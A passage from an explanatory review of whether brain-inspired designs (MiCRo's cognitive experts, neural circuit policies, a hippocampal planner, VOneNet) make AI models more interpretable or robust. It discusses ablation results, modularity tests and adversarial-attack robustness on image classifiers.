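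In the last stage, they trained the whole model on about 939,000 general instructions and answers, roughly 300 times as many examples as before. Nothing in this stage required each expert to keep its function, but the routing hardly changed.

### One sentence on its way through the layers

Suppose MiCRo writes "Priya felt sorry for her brother, so she gave him 3 of her 8 apples and kept 5." The sentence and its routing are invented, but they follow the patterns that AlKhamissi and colleagues report. In the first few layers, the routers send most tokens to the language expert. In later layers, "felt sorry for" would go mainly to the social expert and "3 of her 8" to the logic expert. The world expert might process "brother" and "apples", since it tends to track the people and things in mathematical word problems.

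A language model predicts the next token while it processes the current one, so it must do the subtraction by the time it finishes processing "kept". In the tenth layer, the router might give that token scores of 0.75 for logic, 0.15 for world, 0.06 for language and 0.04 for social. Only the logic expert then processes the token fully. Its attention step can draw on all the earlier tokens, including those that went to other experts, and here it would need to find the 8 and the 3. Its feed-forward step transforms the result, and the router in the eleventh layer selects an expert again.

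A single label simplifies a token's route through the model. The version of MiCRo with 1 billion parameters has 16 layers with four experts each, so a token could take 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, routes. To summarise the routing, AlKhamissi and colleagues ignore the first four layers and label each token with the expert it was sent to most often in the other 12. A token that went to logic five times, world four times and social three times would count as "logic".

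### Does the division reduce performance?

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared MiCRo with two models trained on the same data. One was a dense model without experts. The other had the same experts and training stages as MiCRo, but in the first stage each sentence went to a random expert. Comparing MiCRo with this second model separates the effect of having four experts from the effect of training them for different functions.

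The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and average accuracy across four benchmarks: GSM8K, harder mathematics, exam questions (MMLU) and reasoning puzzles (BBH).

| Parameters in the original model | GSM8K: dense | GSM8K: random experts | GSM8K: MiCRo | Average: dense | Average: random experts | Average: MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 13.2% |
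| 360 million | 15.0% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| 1 billion | 36.8% | 30.5% | 34.7% | 25.4% | 22.2% | 25.1% |
| 3 billion | 58.0% | 51.6% | 57.2% | 41.3% | 37.8% | 39.4% |

In the two larger models, dividing the layers at random reduced accuracy, and giving the experts different jobs recovered some or most of the loss. At 3 billion parameters, nearly all of the recovery was in mathematics. On exam questions and puzzles, MiCRo and the random version scored almost the same, and both did worse than the dense model. MiCRo scored 45.4% on the exam questions and the dense model scored 48.6%, a gap much larger than the statistical uncertainty. So the claim that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models is slightly overstated at the largest size. MiCRo also stores four copies of each layer, although each token uses about as many parameters as in the dense model.

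### Removing experts

Routing shows only which expert processed a token, so AlKhamissi and colleagues also removed experts to test whether the model's accuracy depended on them. Accuracy on both sets of mathematics problems fell substantially without the logic expert and rose slightly without the social expert. In one comparison at 1 billion parameters, removing the expert the researchers judged least relevant raised GSM8K accuracy from 34.7% to 39.0%. These results support the experts' labels, but the gains also mean the router had been sending some tokens to an expert that made the answers worse.

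The experts were harder to tell apart on broader tests. For example, removing the world expert significantly reduced accuracy on BBH's social tasks. The task labels may partly explain this. GPT-4o had sorted the tasks into groups, and its "social" group included recommending films and judging statements about sport, which both require knowledge of the world.

Removing the language expert reduced accuracy on nearly every benchmark, usually to the level of guessing. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare this to the brain, where the language network processes sentences before other systems use them. But they note that people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage, can keep their general reasoning ability, so MiCRo's language expert does not closely match the function of the brain's language network. The expert processes most tokens in the early layers, so removing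 it breaks a step that every task needs.

To steer MiCRo, AlKhamissi and colleagues kept only the language expert and one other. When they kept the logic expert, the model answered one illogical question with step-by-step reasoning and some Python code. When they kept the social expert, it replied with a reflective question. These examples don't show how reliably a user could control the model's style.

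### A brain test that missed the social expert

Neuroscientists find the language network in a person's brain with a test called a localizer. They record brain activity while the person reads sentences and strings of nonsense words, and look for regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran similar tests on MiCRo and picked out the 1% of units that responded most selectively in each. The language test mostly identified units in the language expert, and the test for the multiple demand network mostly identified units in the logic expert. But the theory of mind test did not pick out the social expert.

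They suggest that the cause was a small dataset, because the theory of mind test had only 10 pairs of contrasting texts, compared with 240 for language and 100 for multiple demand. This is plausible because a unit with no real preference has a 1 in 512 chance of responding more to the same kind of text in all ten pairs. If a model had 100,000 such units, about 200 would look perfectly selective by luck.

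However, social reasoning may really be spread over several experts, and ten pairs are too few to rule this out either. A larger set of texts would help distinguish the two explanations. For now, the evidence that the social expert does the job of the brain network it is modelled on comes from the routing and the ablations.

### What the route leaves hidden

If MiCRo wrongly wrote that Priya kept 6 apples, the route might show that the logic expert processed "kept" in most layers, but not whether the expert had used the wrong numbers or subtracted incorrectly. In the 1-billion-parameter model, each expert has about 60 million weights per layer, and MiCRo's training doesn't limit activity or connections in a way that would encourage each unit to have a single meaning. Someone looking for the mistake would face much the same problem as with a conventional transformer.

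The route doesn't fully separate the experts' influence. The logic expert's attention step can use tokens that the social expert changed in an earlier layer, so a social judgment could affect a calculation that appears entirely logical.

The readable labels also probably do not depend on likeness to the brain. The model with random experts has a complete record of its routes too, but its experts have no distinct functions to label. The difference comes from the phrases that GPT-4o labelled for the first stage of training. The four categories came from neuroscience, but AlKhamissi and colleagues say that the method could use any meaningful division, such as technical fields or natural languages. Someone could test whether the brain's categories have an advantage by training a version with other experts, such as law, medicine, sport and cooking.

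The method also depends on whether the experts share an attention step, a design detail that has nothing to do with the brain. Experts in standard mixture-of-experts models share the attention step but have separate feed-forward steps. When AlKhamissi and colleagues built MiCRo this way, the experts specialised at 1 billion parameters but not at 1.7 or 3 billion.

### Specialisation that nobody designed

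Designers may not need to impose this division if conventional models develop it on their own. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for it in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They gave the models 46 tasks in four groups that correspond to human brain networks: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

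For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the correct answer with the formula

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is how much the model's preference for the original answer would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on the original question and 0.5 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron with the same activation on both questions scores zero, however active it is.

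Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same group and 3.0% for tasks in different groups. At 12.9%, two related tasks share roughly 23 of every 100 top neurons.

They then ablated the top neurons for one task by giving them the activations they had on the alternative question, and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same group and 2.5 points on tasks in other groups. The size of the effect varied a lot:

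| Neurons removed | Drop on other tasks in the same group | Drop on tasks in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and about two-thirds of the same-group comparisons, so it strongly influences the average. If each group counts equally, the average drop within a group is about 19 points. The pattern is still clear, but the evidence is much weaker for social neurons than for formal ones.

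Han and colleagues also checked whether the groups simply reflect different vocabulary. GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. They found that similarity between the questions could not fully explain the overlaps. The comparison with human brains is less certain. Many of the 46 tasks have no direct brain recordings, so the researchers assigned them to networks according to what neuroscientists believe each network does.

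The result weakens one reason for copying the brain. Nothing in these models' training penalised activity or long connections, so specialisation evidently doesn't require a brain's energy limits. Han and colleagues suggest that different kinds of reasoning are kept apart in the models because this stops them from interfering with each other. But the physical, social and formal neurons are mostly in the same middle and late layers, so a person can't see the groups on a diagram without first running an analysis like this one.

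### A model with experts but few clear modules

A mixture-of-experts model already has visible parts, which might make it easier to interpret. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this on Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. Its routers choose eight experts for each token. Cohere didn't assign the experts particular jobs.

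Salomone and colleagues recorded which experts the routers favoured for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They grouped the 16 experts most strongly associated with each into a family, and registered the six families as predictions before removing any experts. To count as a module, a family had to pass two tests. Removing it had to harm performance on its own kind of text clearly more than removing 16 random experts did. It also had to harm performance on any other kind of text they compared at most a third as much as on its own.

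They measured damage as the rise in the model's average loss per token. For example, a rise of 1.80 for Arabic means that the model gave the correct next token, on average, about a sixth of the probability it had given it before.

| Family removed | Rise in loss on its own text | Threshold from random experts | Largest rise on other text | Passes the registered rule | Passes the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
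| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No, narrowly | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not tested | No | No |

Only Arabic passes the stricter rule, which accounts for the uncertainty in each measurement. Salomone and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent modularity disappears, though this depends on using the stricter rule, since three families passed the rule the researchers had registered. But the results also changed with the type of measurement. Spanish looked like a clean module on one collection of texts and not on another. Removing the mathematics experts reduced accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and by 11 on general reasoning,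 which looks like one shared ability rather than a mathematics module. These accuracy tests were small, though, and the 16 points represent four of 25 problems.

To check that their method could detect specialisation, they analysed the routing in another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found the separate language and task experts that earlier researchers had reported. They also repeated the ablations on a full-precision version of Command A+, and again only Arabic passed the stricter rule.

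How often the routers chose an expert was a poor guide to its importance. Removing up to 32 of the most widely used experts reduced accuracy on general reasoning by only about 11 points. The ablations are therefore better evidence of what MiCRo's experts do than its routing diagrams, which are not sufficient on their own.

### How both results can be true

Han and colleagues found clear specialisation and Salomone and colleagues found very little, but they measured different things. Han and colleagues treated mathematics and code as one group, because people seem to use the same brain network for both. They would therefore have counted neurons shared by mathematics and code as evidence for modularity. Salomone and colleagues treated the two as separate, so when removing the code experts damaged performance on mathematics, they counted that against modularity. Similarly, Arabic, Chinese and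 Spanish would all belong to Han and colleagues' single language group.

The size of the parts removed also matters. Suppose an expert has 1,000 neurons, of which ten are essential for arithmetic and ten others for history. Removing the ten arithmetic neurons would harm only arithmetic, but removing the whole expert would harm both. Han and colleagues removed 0.1% of the neurons, chosen for their estimated effect on a task. Salomone and colleagues removed an eighth of the experts, chosen by how the routers used them. They also seem to have removed the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer may be unrelated to expert 30 in the next. Choosing experts separately for each layer might reveal more distinct modules.

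The paired questions also make specialisation easier to find. A neuron that does the same essential work for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, so machinery that many tasks share tends not to appear on any list. Removing whole experts can damage that shared machinery. Han and colleagues also averaged the damage over all other tasks, whereas Salomone and colleagues judged a family by the worst damage it did elsewhere.

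A model can therefore have many specialised neurons without having specialised blocks. (The models also differed, since the six in Han's study are dense and Command A+ is not.) MiCRo's design may help by collecting related computations into a block that people can find and switch off. But if specialised neurons develop anyway, researchers can also look for them in an ordinary model.

### A shared workspace in an ordinary model

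Dividing a model into specialists doesn't explain how it combines their results. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, the brain combines results by making a small part of its information widely available to specialised systems. People can report and reason about this information, while most other processing stays automatic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, developed something with similar functions without being designed to.

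Anthropic researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens to find representations that the model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't mention them. They call the set of these representations the J-space. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space also carries intermediate steps when the model reasons without writing them down. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

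The J-space could be more useful than a list of experts for tracing an answer. If the question was about a currency, MiCRo's route might show that the world expert processed it, whereas the J-space might show that the model was using the concept "France". A workspace is also compatible with Han's specialised neurons, since in the theory, separate systems share information. A workspace might explain some of the overlap between mathematics and general reasoning in Command A+, but nobody has tested this.

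The finding comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and outside researchers have only begun to examine it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, and they discussed the work with Anthropic while it was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions.

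Even a perfect reading of the J-space would leave much of the model unexplained. Anthropic reports that Claude doesn't need it for fluent speech, correct grammar or the recall of simple facts. If the model automatically recalls a fact incorrectly, the error might therefore not appear there.

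## Can a small controller modelled on an animal's circuit be read in full?

Nobody can examine every part of a model as large as Claude, but some jobs need only a tiny network. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a control circuit with 19 units and 253 connections that can steer a car (*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, 2020). They modelled it on the roundworm *C. elegans*, so its units respond over time somewhat like the worm's neurons and its wiring follows the worm's general layout, but it learns by backpropagation. In *New deep learning models*, the Austrian research institute ISTA presented this kind of borrowing from biology as a resource for "high-performance interpretable AI".

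### Four stages of wiring

A neural circuit policy (NCP) has four stages. Sensory units receive the input, interneurons combine it, command neurons determine the response, and motor neurons carry it out. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) explains that signals mostly run forward out of the sensory units and into the motor neurons, but many loops link the interneurons and command neurons.

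In the car, 32 numbers computed from the camera image replace the sensory units. If each of the 19 units received signals from all 32 inputs and all 19 units, the circuit would have 19 × (32 + 19) = 969 connections. It has about a quarter of these, so it is much less sparse than the transformers in which Gao and colleagues kept only one weight in a thousand.

The resemblance to the worm has become looser over time. An earlier controller, in *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, 2018), used the actual circuit that controls the worm's reflex response to a tap. A search procedure found new strengths for the synapses, and the circuit then parked a small robot. The 2020 design keeps the order of the stages but not the worm's individual connections. On the project's GitHub page, the researchers call it "loosely inspired" by the worm's nervous system.

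### How an input changes a unit's speed

The circuit consists of liquid time-constant units, which Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*. The activity x of such a unit changes continuously. *FLUID* (2026) gives an equation equivalent to

dx/dt = −x/τ + f × (A − x)

where dx/dt is the rate at which the activity changes. The first term makes the activity fade, and the time constant τ sets how slowly. The second term pulls the activity towards a level A. The strength of the pull, f, depends on the unit's inputs and its current activity. Collecting the terms that contain x gives

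dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) × x + f × A

so f has two effects. It helps determine the level at which the activity settles, and it shortens the effective time constant, which is 1/(1/τ + f).

Suppose τ is 1 second, A is 1, and the unit starts with no activity. A strong input makes f equal to 4, and for simplicity f stays fixed. The activity rises at a rate of −5 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 per second, so after a step of 0.05 seconds it is about 0.2. The rate is now −5 × 0.2 + 4 = 3 per second, so the next step takes the activity to 0.35. The activity eventually settles at 4/5 = 0.8, with an effective time constant of 0.2 seconds. If a weak input makes f only 0.25, the first step takes the activity to 0.0125. It eventually settles at 0.2, and the time constant is 0.8 seconds, four times as long.

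In a standard continuous-time network, each unit's time constant is fixed, so a stronger input raises the unit's level but doesn't make it settle any faster. A liquid unit's time constant can change, so the unit can react quickly to a sharp bend and slowly to a gentle one. An observer can therefore track both how active a unit is and how fast it is currently responding, and Lechner and colleagues plotted both for every unit during a drive.

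### Nineteen units on the road

Lechner and colleagues compared the NCP with three other controllers, using a 193-gigabyte driving dataset. One was a convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, and had no memory of earlier frames. The other two were recurrent networks: an LSTM, which uses gates to control what it remembers, and a continuous-time network with fixed time constants.

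A passive test compared each controller's steering with a human driver's on recorded video. In active tests, the controllers steered a car using camera images that were either clean or had added noise with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The LSTM did best in the passive test but didn't drive properly when there were disturbances. Lechner and colleagues report that the NCP was more robust than much larger systems. A low error on recorded video is therefore a poor guide to how well a controller will drive.

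Hasani made stronger claims about readability to AIhub in *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020). He said that maps of the network's attention highlighted the curbside and the horizon, and that the researchers could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. He said this would be impossible for larger deep learning models.

Some of the evidence for these roles comes from plots of each unit's activity along the route and against the steering angle. The circuit's small size helps here, because a person can look at the plots for all 19 units. But the plots show only correlations, and ablating units would be a stronger test. Because of the loops, a unit's effect also depends on what the others are doing, so labelling each unit separately doesn't explain the circuit.

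### Most of the network comes before the circuit

A convolutional network first reduces the camera image to 32 numbers, and the circuit's 19 units receive those numbers instead of the image. The circuit has roughly a thousand trainable parameters, a few for each connection and unit, whereas the image-processing layers have tens of thousands. A complete explanation of the circuit would therefore cover only a few percent of the system's trainable parameters.

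Many mistakes would start in the missing part, the convolutional network. If it mistook a long shadow for the edge of the road, the 19 units might respond exactly as they should to the numbers they receive, and the car would still steer the wrong way. Someone reading the circuit could say which inputs had caused the turn, but not why the shadow had produced those inputs. The attention maps help a little because they show which parts of the image matter. But the convolutional layers are what find the curbside in an image, so the maps are not evidence that the worm-like circuit is readable.

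Comparisons of size are easy to misread for a similar reason. Yuan (2020) reports that the whole system is 63 times smaller than the convolutional baseline and that its control circuit is 970 times sparser than the LSTM. If the second figure compares numbers of connections, it seems to be ten times too high. An LSTM with 64 cells, as in one of the paper's comparisons, has 4 × 64 × (32 + 64) = 24,576 connection weights if it reads the same 32 inputs, which is about 97 times the NCP's 253 connections. The NCP is still far smaller, so comparing it with a larger LSTM can't separate the effect of worm-like wiring from the effect of size.

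### Measuring how readable the units are

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022), Wang, Xiao and colleagues, including Hasani, made a fairer comparison. They gave six kinds of controller similar numbers of units and trained them on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a simulated two-legged robot run, and keeping a car in its lane in a simulator based on real driving data.

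For each unit, Wang and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict its activity from facts about the world, such as the pendulum's angle and speed. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "the angle is positive and the speed is below 1". They counted the rules for each unit and the conditions in each rule, because an earlier study had found that people respond more slowly to longer explanations and like them less. They did not ask people to read the rules from this study.

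They also measured the information gap, which is how much more information the best unit carries about a rule than the next best unit does. Suppose the car is to the right of the lane's centre half the time, so knowing whether it is there gives one bit of information. If one unit's activity provides 0.6 bits of this information and the next best unit provides 0.2, the gap is 0.4. The full measure also corrects for overlap between rules. Another measure, modularity, is high when each unit carries information about one rule and little about the others.

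| Controller | Running: information gap | Running: rules per unit | Driving: information gap | Driving: rules per unit | Driving: modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.18 | 5.66 | 0.14 | 4.88 | 0.970 |
| GRU | 0.18 | 5.78 | 0.16 | 3.88 | 0.980 |
| LSTM | 0.15 | 5.62 | 0.20 | 4.25 | 0.985 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.19 | 6.00 | 0.16 | 5.25 | 0.977 |
| CfC | 0.16 | 5.94 | 0.14 | 5.50 | 0.968 |
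| NCP | 0.22 | 3.94 | 0.39 | 4.12 | 0.977 |

The GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the ODE-RNN and CfC are continuous-time networks without the worm's four stages.

On the running task, the NCP needed fewer rules per unit, by much more than its five training runs varied. Its information gap was also the highest, but its runs varied enough that this lead could be partly luck. In driving, the NCP had twice the information gap of the next best controller, but the GRU needed slightly fewer and shorter rules, and both the GRU and LSTM had higher modularity. The driving results include no measure of variation between runs.

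Wang and colleagues' conclusion that NCPs are consistently the most interpretable is a little too strong for driving. A network can score well on the information gap when only one unit tracks a situation, even if that unit also tracks several others. Modularity comes closer to measuring whether each unit has a single meaning, and the NCP had no advantage on that measure in driving.

Some individual units were easy to describe. In the running robot, one NCP unit followed the phases of the stride. Another was most active when the robot was at risk of falling, for example because a foot had landed too early. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such units to detect failures, which could be useful even if the rest of the circuit remained unclear. For the pendulum, NCP units specialised in different combinations of angle and speed, but units in the other networks behaved similarly.

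The rules have two further limits. Each rule describes a single moment, although recurrent networks also use their memory of earlier moments. The rules also use variables that people chose in advance. In driving, for example, they refer to the car's heading and its distance from the lane's centre, but do not describe how the network works these out from an image.

### From 19 units to billions of weights

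*Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, links these small circuits to language models. Liquid units are slow to run because a program has to solve their equations in many small steps. CfC networks replaced these steps with a formula that approximates the solution. The survey lists LFM2, a family of language models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, as "liquid-inspired". LFM2 comes from Liquid AI, which Hasani, Lechner and two of their co-authors founded.

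LFM2 retains little of the worm-based design. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), most of its blocks are gated short convolutions, which combine each token with a few of its neighbours. The smallest model has 16 layers, six of which use attention, and all the models have ordinary feed-forward steps. The largest model uses a mixture of experts in all but its first two layers. These blocks have no interneurons, command neurons or differential equation for each unit.

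The gates are LFM2's closest remaining link to liquid networks. They multiply signals by amounts that depend on the input, much as a liquid unit's input changes how strongly the unit responds. But LSTMs have used gates since the 1990s, so they don't make LFM2 especially brain-like.

The claim of readability hasn't carried over either. Liquid AI chose the blocks with a search that ran candidate designs on real hardware, and the report justifies the result by its quality, speed and memory use. None of these criteria favours a network that people can read. Hasani argued in 2020 that his team could identify the role of every cell because the network was small. By that argument, a model with 350 million parameters should be as hard to read as any other large network, even if its design descends from a readable one.

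### A planner that follows a map

Brain-inspired systems can also be small because they do only one kind of job. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner modelled on the hippocampus and nearby areas, which help animals find their way. The planner copies the idea of a mental map, the use of random noise, and learning by local rules. It extends an earlier planner that always chose the best-looking action, described in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* (Stöckl, Yang and Maass, 2024).

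The planner represents every situation as a point on a map. While exploring, it learns how far and in which direction each action moves it. It also learns a table of weights, W, that works in reverse and converts a movement on the map into the action that would cause it. To plan, it calculates

scores = W × (goal − current position)

and takes the possible action with the highest score, after adding some noise. It then works out where that action would lead and repeats the calculation from there, without doing anything in the real world yet.

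Suppose the planner is at (1, 1), the goal is at (4, 2), and the actions are steps of length 1 in the four compass directions. The goal is 3 units east and 1 unit north, so east scores 3, north 1, south −1 and west −3. The planner therefore simulates a step east. If a wall blocks that step, the planner rules it out and tries north. Noise sometimes makes it select a lower-scoring action, so repeated attempts produce different routes.

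Lin and colleagues tested the planner on three kinds of task. It found routes through a square arena, including a quarter it had never explored. In random networks of points, it found short paths between any two of them. It also took apart silhouettes made of small blocks. After learning from silhouettes with five blocks, it solved nearly all the test silhouettes with eight. In a press release from Graz University of Technology (2026), Maass describes the work as at a relatively early stage, and his team says it isn't meant to rival large language models.

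Lin and colleagues call the network "transparent" but report no test of how well people can interpret it. The best support for that description is the network's arithmetic, which is especially easy to follow in the silhouette task. Each coordinate of the map is one pixel of a 10 × 10 picture, and each of the 664 possible actions removes a particular block from a particular place. After training, the weights for an action mark the pixels that the block covers. The planner scores the action by adding up the number of empty neighbours each of those pixels has.

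For example, a straight bar of three pixels might stick out from the rest of a silhouette. The pixel at its free end has three empty neighbours, and each of the others has two, so removing the bar scores 7. Removing a block surrounded by other blocks scores close to 0. Anyone can check this by hand and see that the planner starts with the parts that stick out. But the planner is readable partly because its designers used the picture as the map and wrote the neighbour-counting rule themselves.

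The network of linked points is harder to read. Its map has about 1,000 dimensions, and the planner learns each point's position from random starting values, so a single coordinate needn't mean anything. A person can still confirm that an action scored highest because it led towards the goal on the map, but would have to trust that the map is accurate.

Understanding the scoring rule makes one kind of failure predictable. A planner that heads straight for its goal is likely to get stuck behind a U-shaped wall, because the way out first leads away from the goal. Lin and colleagues report that escaping such traps can require more noise, which may make the planner less stable. More noise also makes the planner's route harder to predict, even though every score is easy to explain.

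The scores are easy to follow because they are weighted sums with an explicit goal, not because the planner resembles a brain. Lin and colleagues compared their planner with conventional search algorithms, which follow rules that programmers wrote. Those algorithms always found the shortest paths, though they searched more. For a task this well defined, someone who wanted a readable planner could use one of them.

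### The worm's pattern or the small size?

NCPs are probably readable mostly because they are small. Every controller that Wang and colleagues tested, including the fully connected one, needed only about four to six short rules per unit. At four rules each, 19 units need 76 rules, which a person could read in an afternoon, but a network with a million units would need 4 million.

The liquid units don't seem to help by themselves. The CfC network, which uses an approximation of them, needed more rules than the GRU and LSTM on both running and driving. If anything biological helped the NCP, it was more likely the wiring.

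Even that is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues scored only the command neurons of the NCP but the whole recurrent layer of the other recurrent networks. The command neurons are a small group close to the output, where activity may naturally correspond to simple decisions. If they scored fewer units in the NCP, one unit would also stand out more easily, which would raise the information gap. A conventional network with a narrow layer before its output might have the same advantages.

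The comparison also didn't include a network with the same number of connections placed at random. Nichele's results with randomly rewired worm connectomes make it doubtful that the exact pattern matters, though that study didn't measure readability. A good test would compare two networks with the same units, the same number of connections and an equally narrow layer before the output, with the worm's four-stage pattern in only one of them.

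## Do brain-like models behave more predictably?

If the resemblance argument is right, a brain-like network should make the same mistakes as people, and changes to its input that don't alter people's answers shouldn't alter its answers either. Vision is a good area to test this because neuroscientists have detailed recordings from the visual areas of monkeys, and conventional vision networks fail in ways that people don't.

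### A model of the visual cortex in front of a network

Adversarial examples work because many tiny changes add up. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of all of them, with weights that average 0.01 in size. An attacker changes each number by 1/255 of the brightness range, one step on an ordinary screen, in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. A person wouldn't notice the change to the image, but it could easily reverse the unit's response. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses backpropagation to find the most damaging direction for every pixel.

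Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, tested whether image-recognition networks that resemble a monkey's visual cortex resist such attacks better. For each of 30 networks, they measured how well its activations predicted the responses of 102 neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The networks that predicted V1 best tended to keep the most accuracy under weak attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three networks whose training had included attacked images.

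A correlation doesn't show that the resemblance causes the stability, so Dapello and colleagues built the resemblance in. Their VOneNet replaces the first block of a conventional vision network with a fixed model of V1. It copies the way units in one brain area respond, and the rest of the network is conventional and learns by backpropagation. The V1 model has three steps:

- It scans the image with 512 filters, each of which looks for stripes of a particular angle and width. Dapello and colleagues drew these properties at random from the distributions that biologists have measured in monkeys.
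- Half of the filters behave like V1's simple cells, which pass on positive responses and turn negative ones into zero. The others behave like complex cells, which respond to a pattern of stripes regardless of exactly where the light and dark bands fall.
- Each unit adds random noise to its response, because a real neuron fires a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same picture. The variance of the noise equals the size of the response.

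An average response corresponds to 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, so the standard deviation of its noise is √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. Later layers must combine many units to work reliably. The noise also stays on after training, so VOneNet can give two different answers to the same photograph. Small deliberate changes might rarely fool such a network even though its answers aren't perfectly repeatable.

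The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacks changed the images too slightly for people to see. The corruptions included 15 ordinary kinds, such as blur, snow and image compression.

| Network | Unaltered images | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Standard network, trained on attacked images | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
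| Standard network, trained on noisy and restyled images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images. VOneNet resisted these attacks almost as well as adversarially trained models without such training, and it lost much less accuracy on unaltered images.

The paper's main result is an 18-point gain over the standard network on altered images, the average of a 34.7-point gain against attacks and a 1.2-point gain on corruptions. So the V1 model made the network much harder to fool on purpose, but hardly any better at handling the conditions most users would meet. In fog, its accuracy was 30.1%, compared with 43.6% for the standard network.

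### How much of the gain comes from noise?

When Dapello and colleagues removed the noise from VOneNet, its accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, which was most of its gain over the standard network. Accuracy on corrupted and unaltered images rose slightly. The V1 filters also contributed to the gain, since adding the same noise to the first block of the standard network produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement.

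Much of the noise's benefit came from its effect on training. When the researchers trained VOneNet with noise but turned the noise off during the attacks, the network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. Its later layers had apparently learned to rely on features that survive noise.

VOneNet predicted the V1 recordings about equally well with and without noise, although one version was far more robust than the other. This is a serious problem for the idea that resembling V1 makes a network stable, at least if resemblance means how well the network predicts these recordings. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge the puzzle and say that much theoretical work remains on when and why matching biology helps.

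The exact biological settings may not matter much either. When Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' properties evenly from the biological range instead of from the measured distributions, accuracy under attack barely changed. Accuracy on corruptions fell by 1.1 points, a relative drop of about 3%. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports a larger relative drop of 8.72% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection of pictures, so the measured distributions may help somewhat with corruptions. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of the processing before V1. Its V1 model for Tiny ImageNet has no noise, so any improvement there must come from the filters and the earlier stages.

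The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes other researchers' version of VOneNet, which combines several V1 models, each tailored to one type of attack or corruption. A monkey has only one V1, so this version is closer to ordinary engineering than to copying the brain.

### Stronger attacks

The attacks in the VOneNet study were weak by the standards of the field. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, which is 8 to 32 times the limit in the comparable VOneNet tests. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and a network with only three layers, so their accuracy figures can't be compared directly with those from the VOneNet study.

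They also tested a front end that was not based on recordings from monkeys. It uses wavelets, fixed mathematical filters that separate an image by scale and orientation, and then adds noise of the same strength to every unit. The table shows two levels of this noise. PGD is a white-box attack that alters the image in small steps (20 here), each chosen to increase the network's error. AutoAttack is a collection of attacks.

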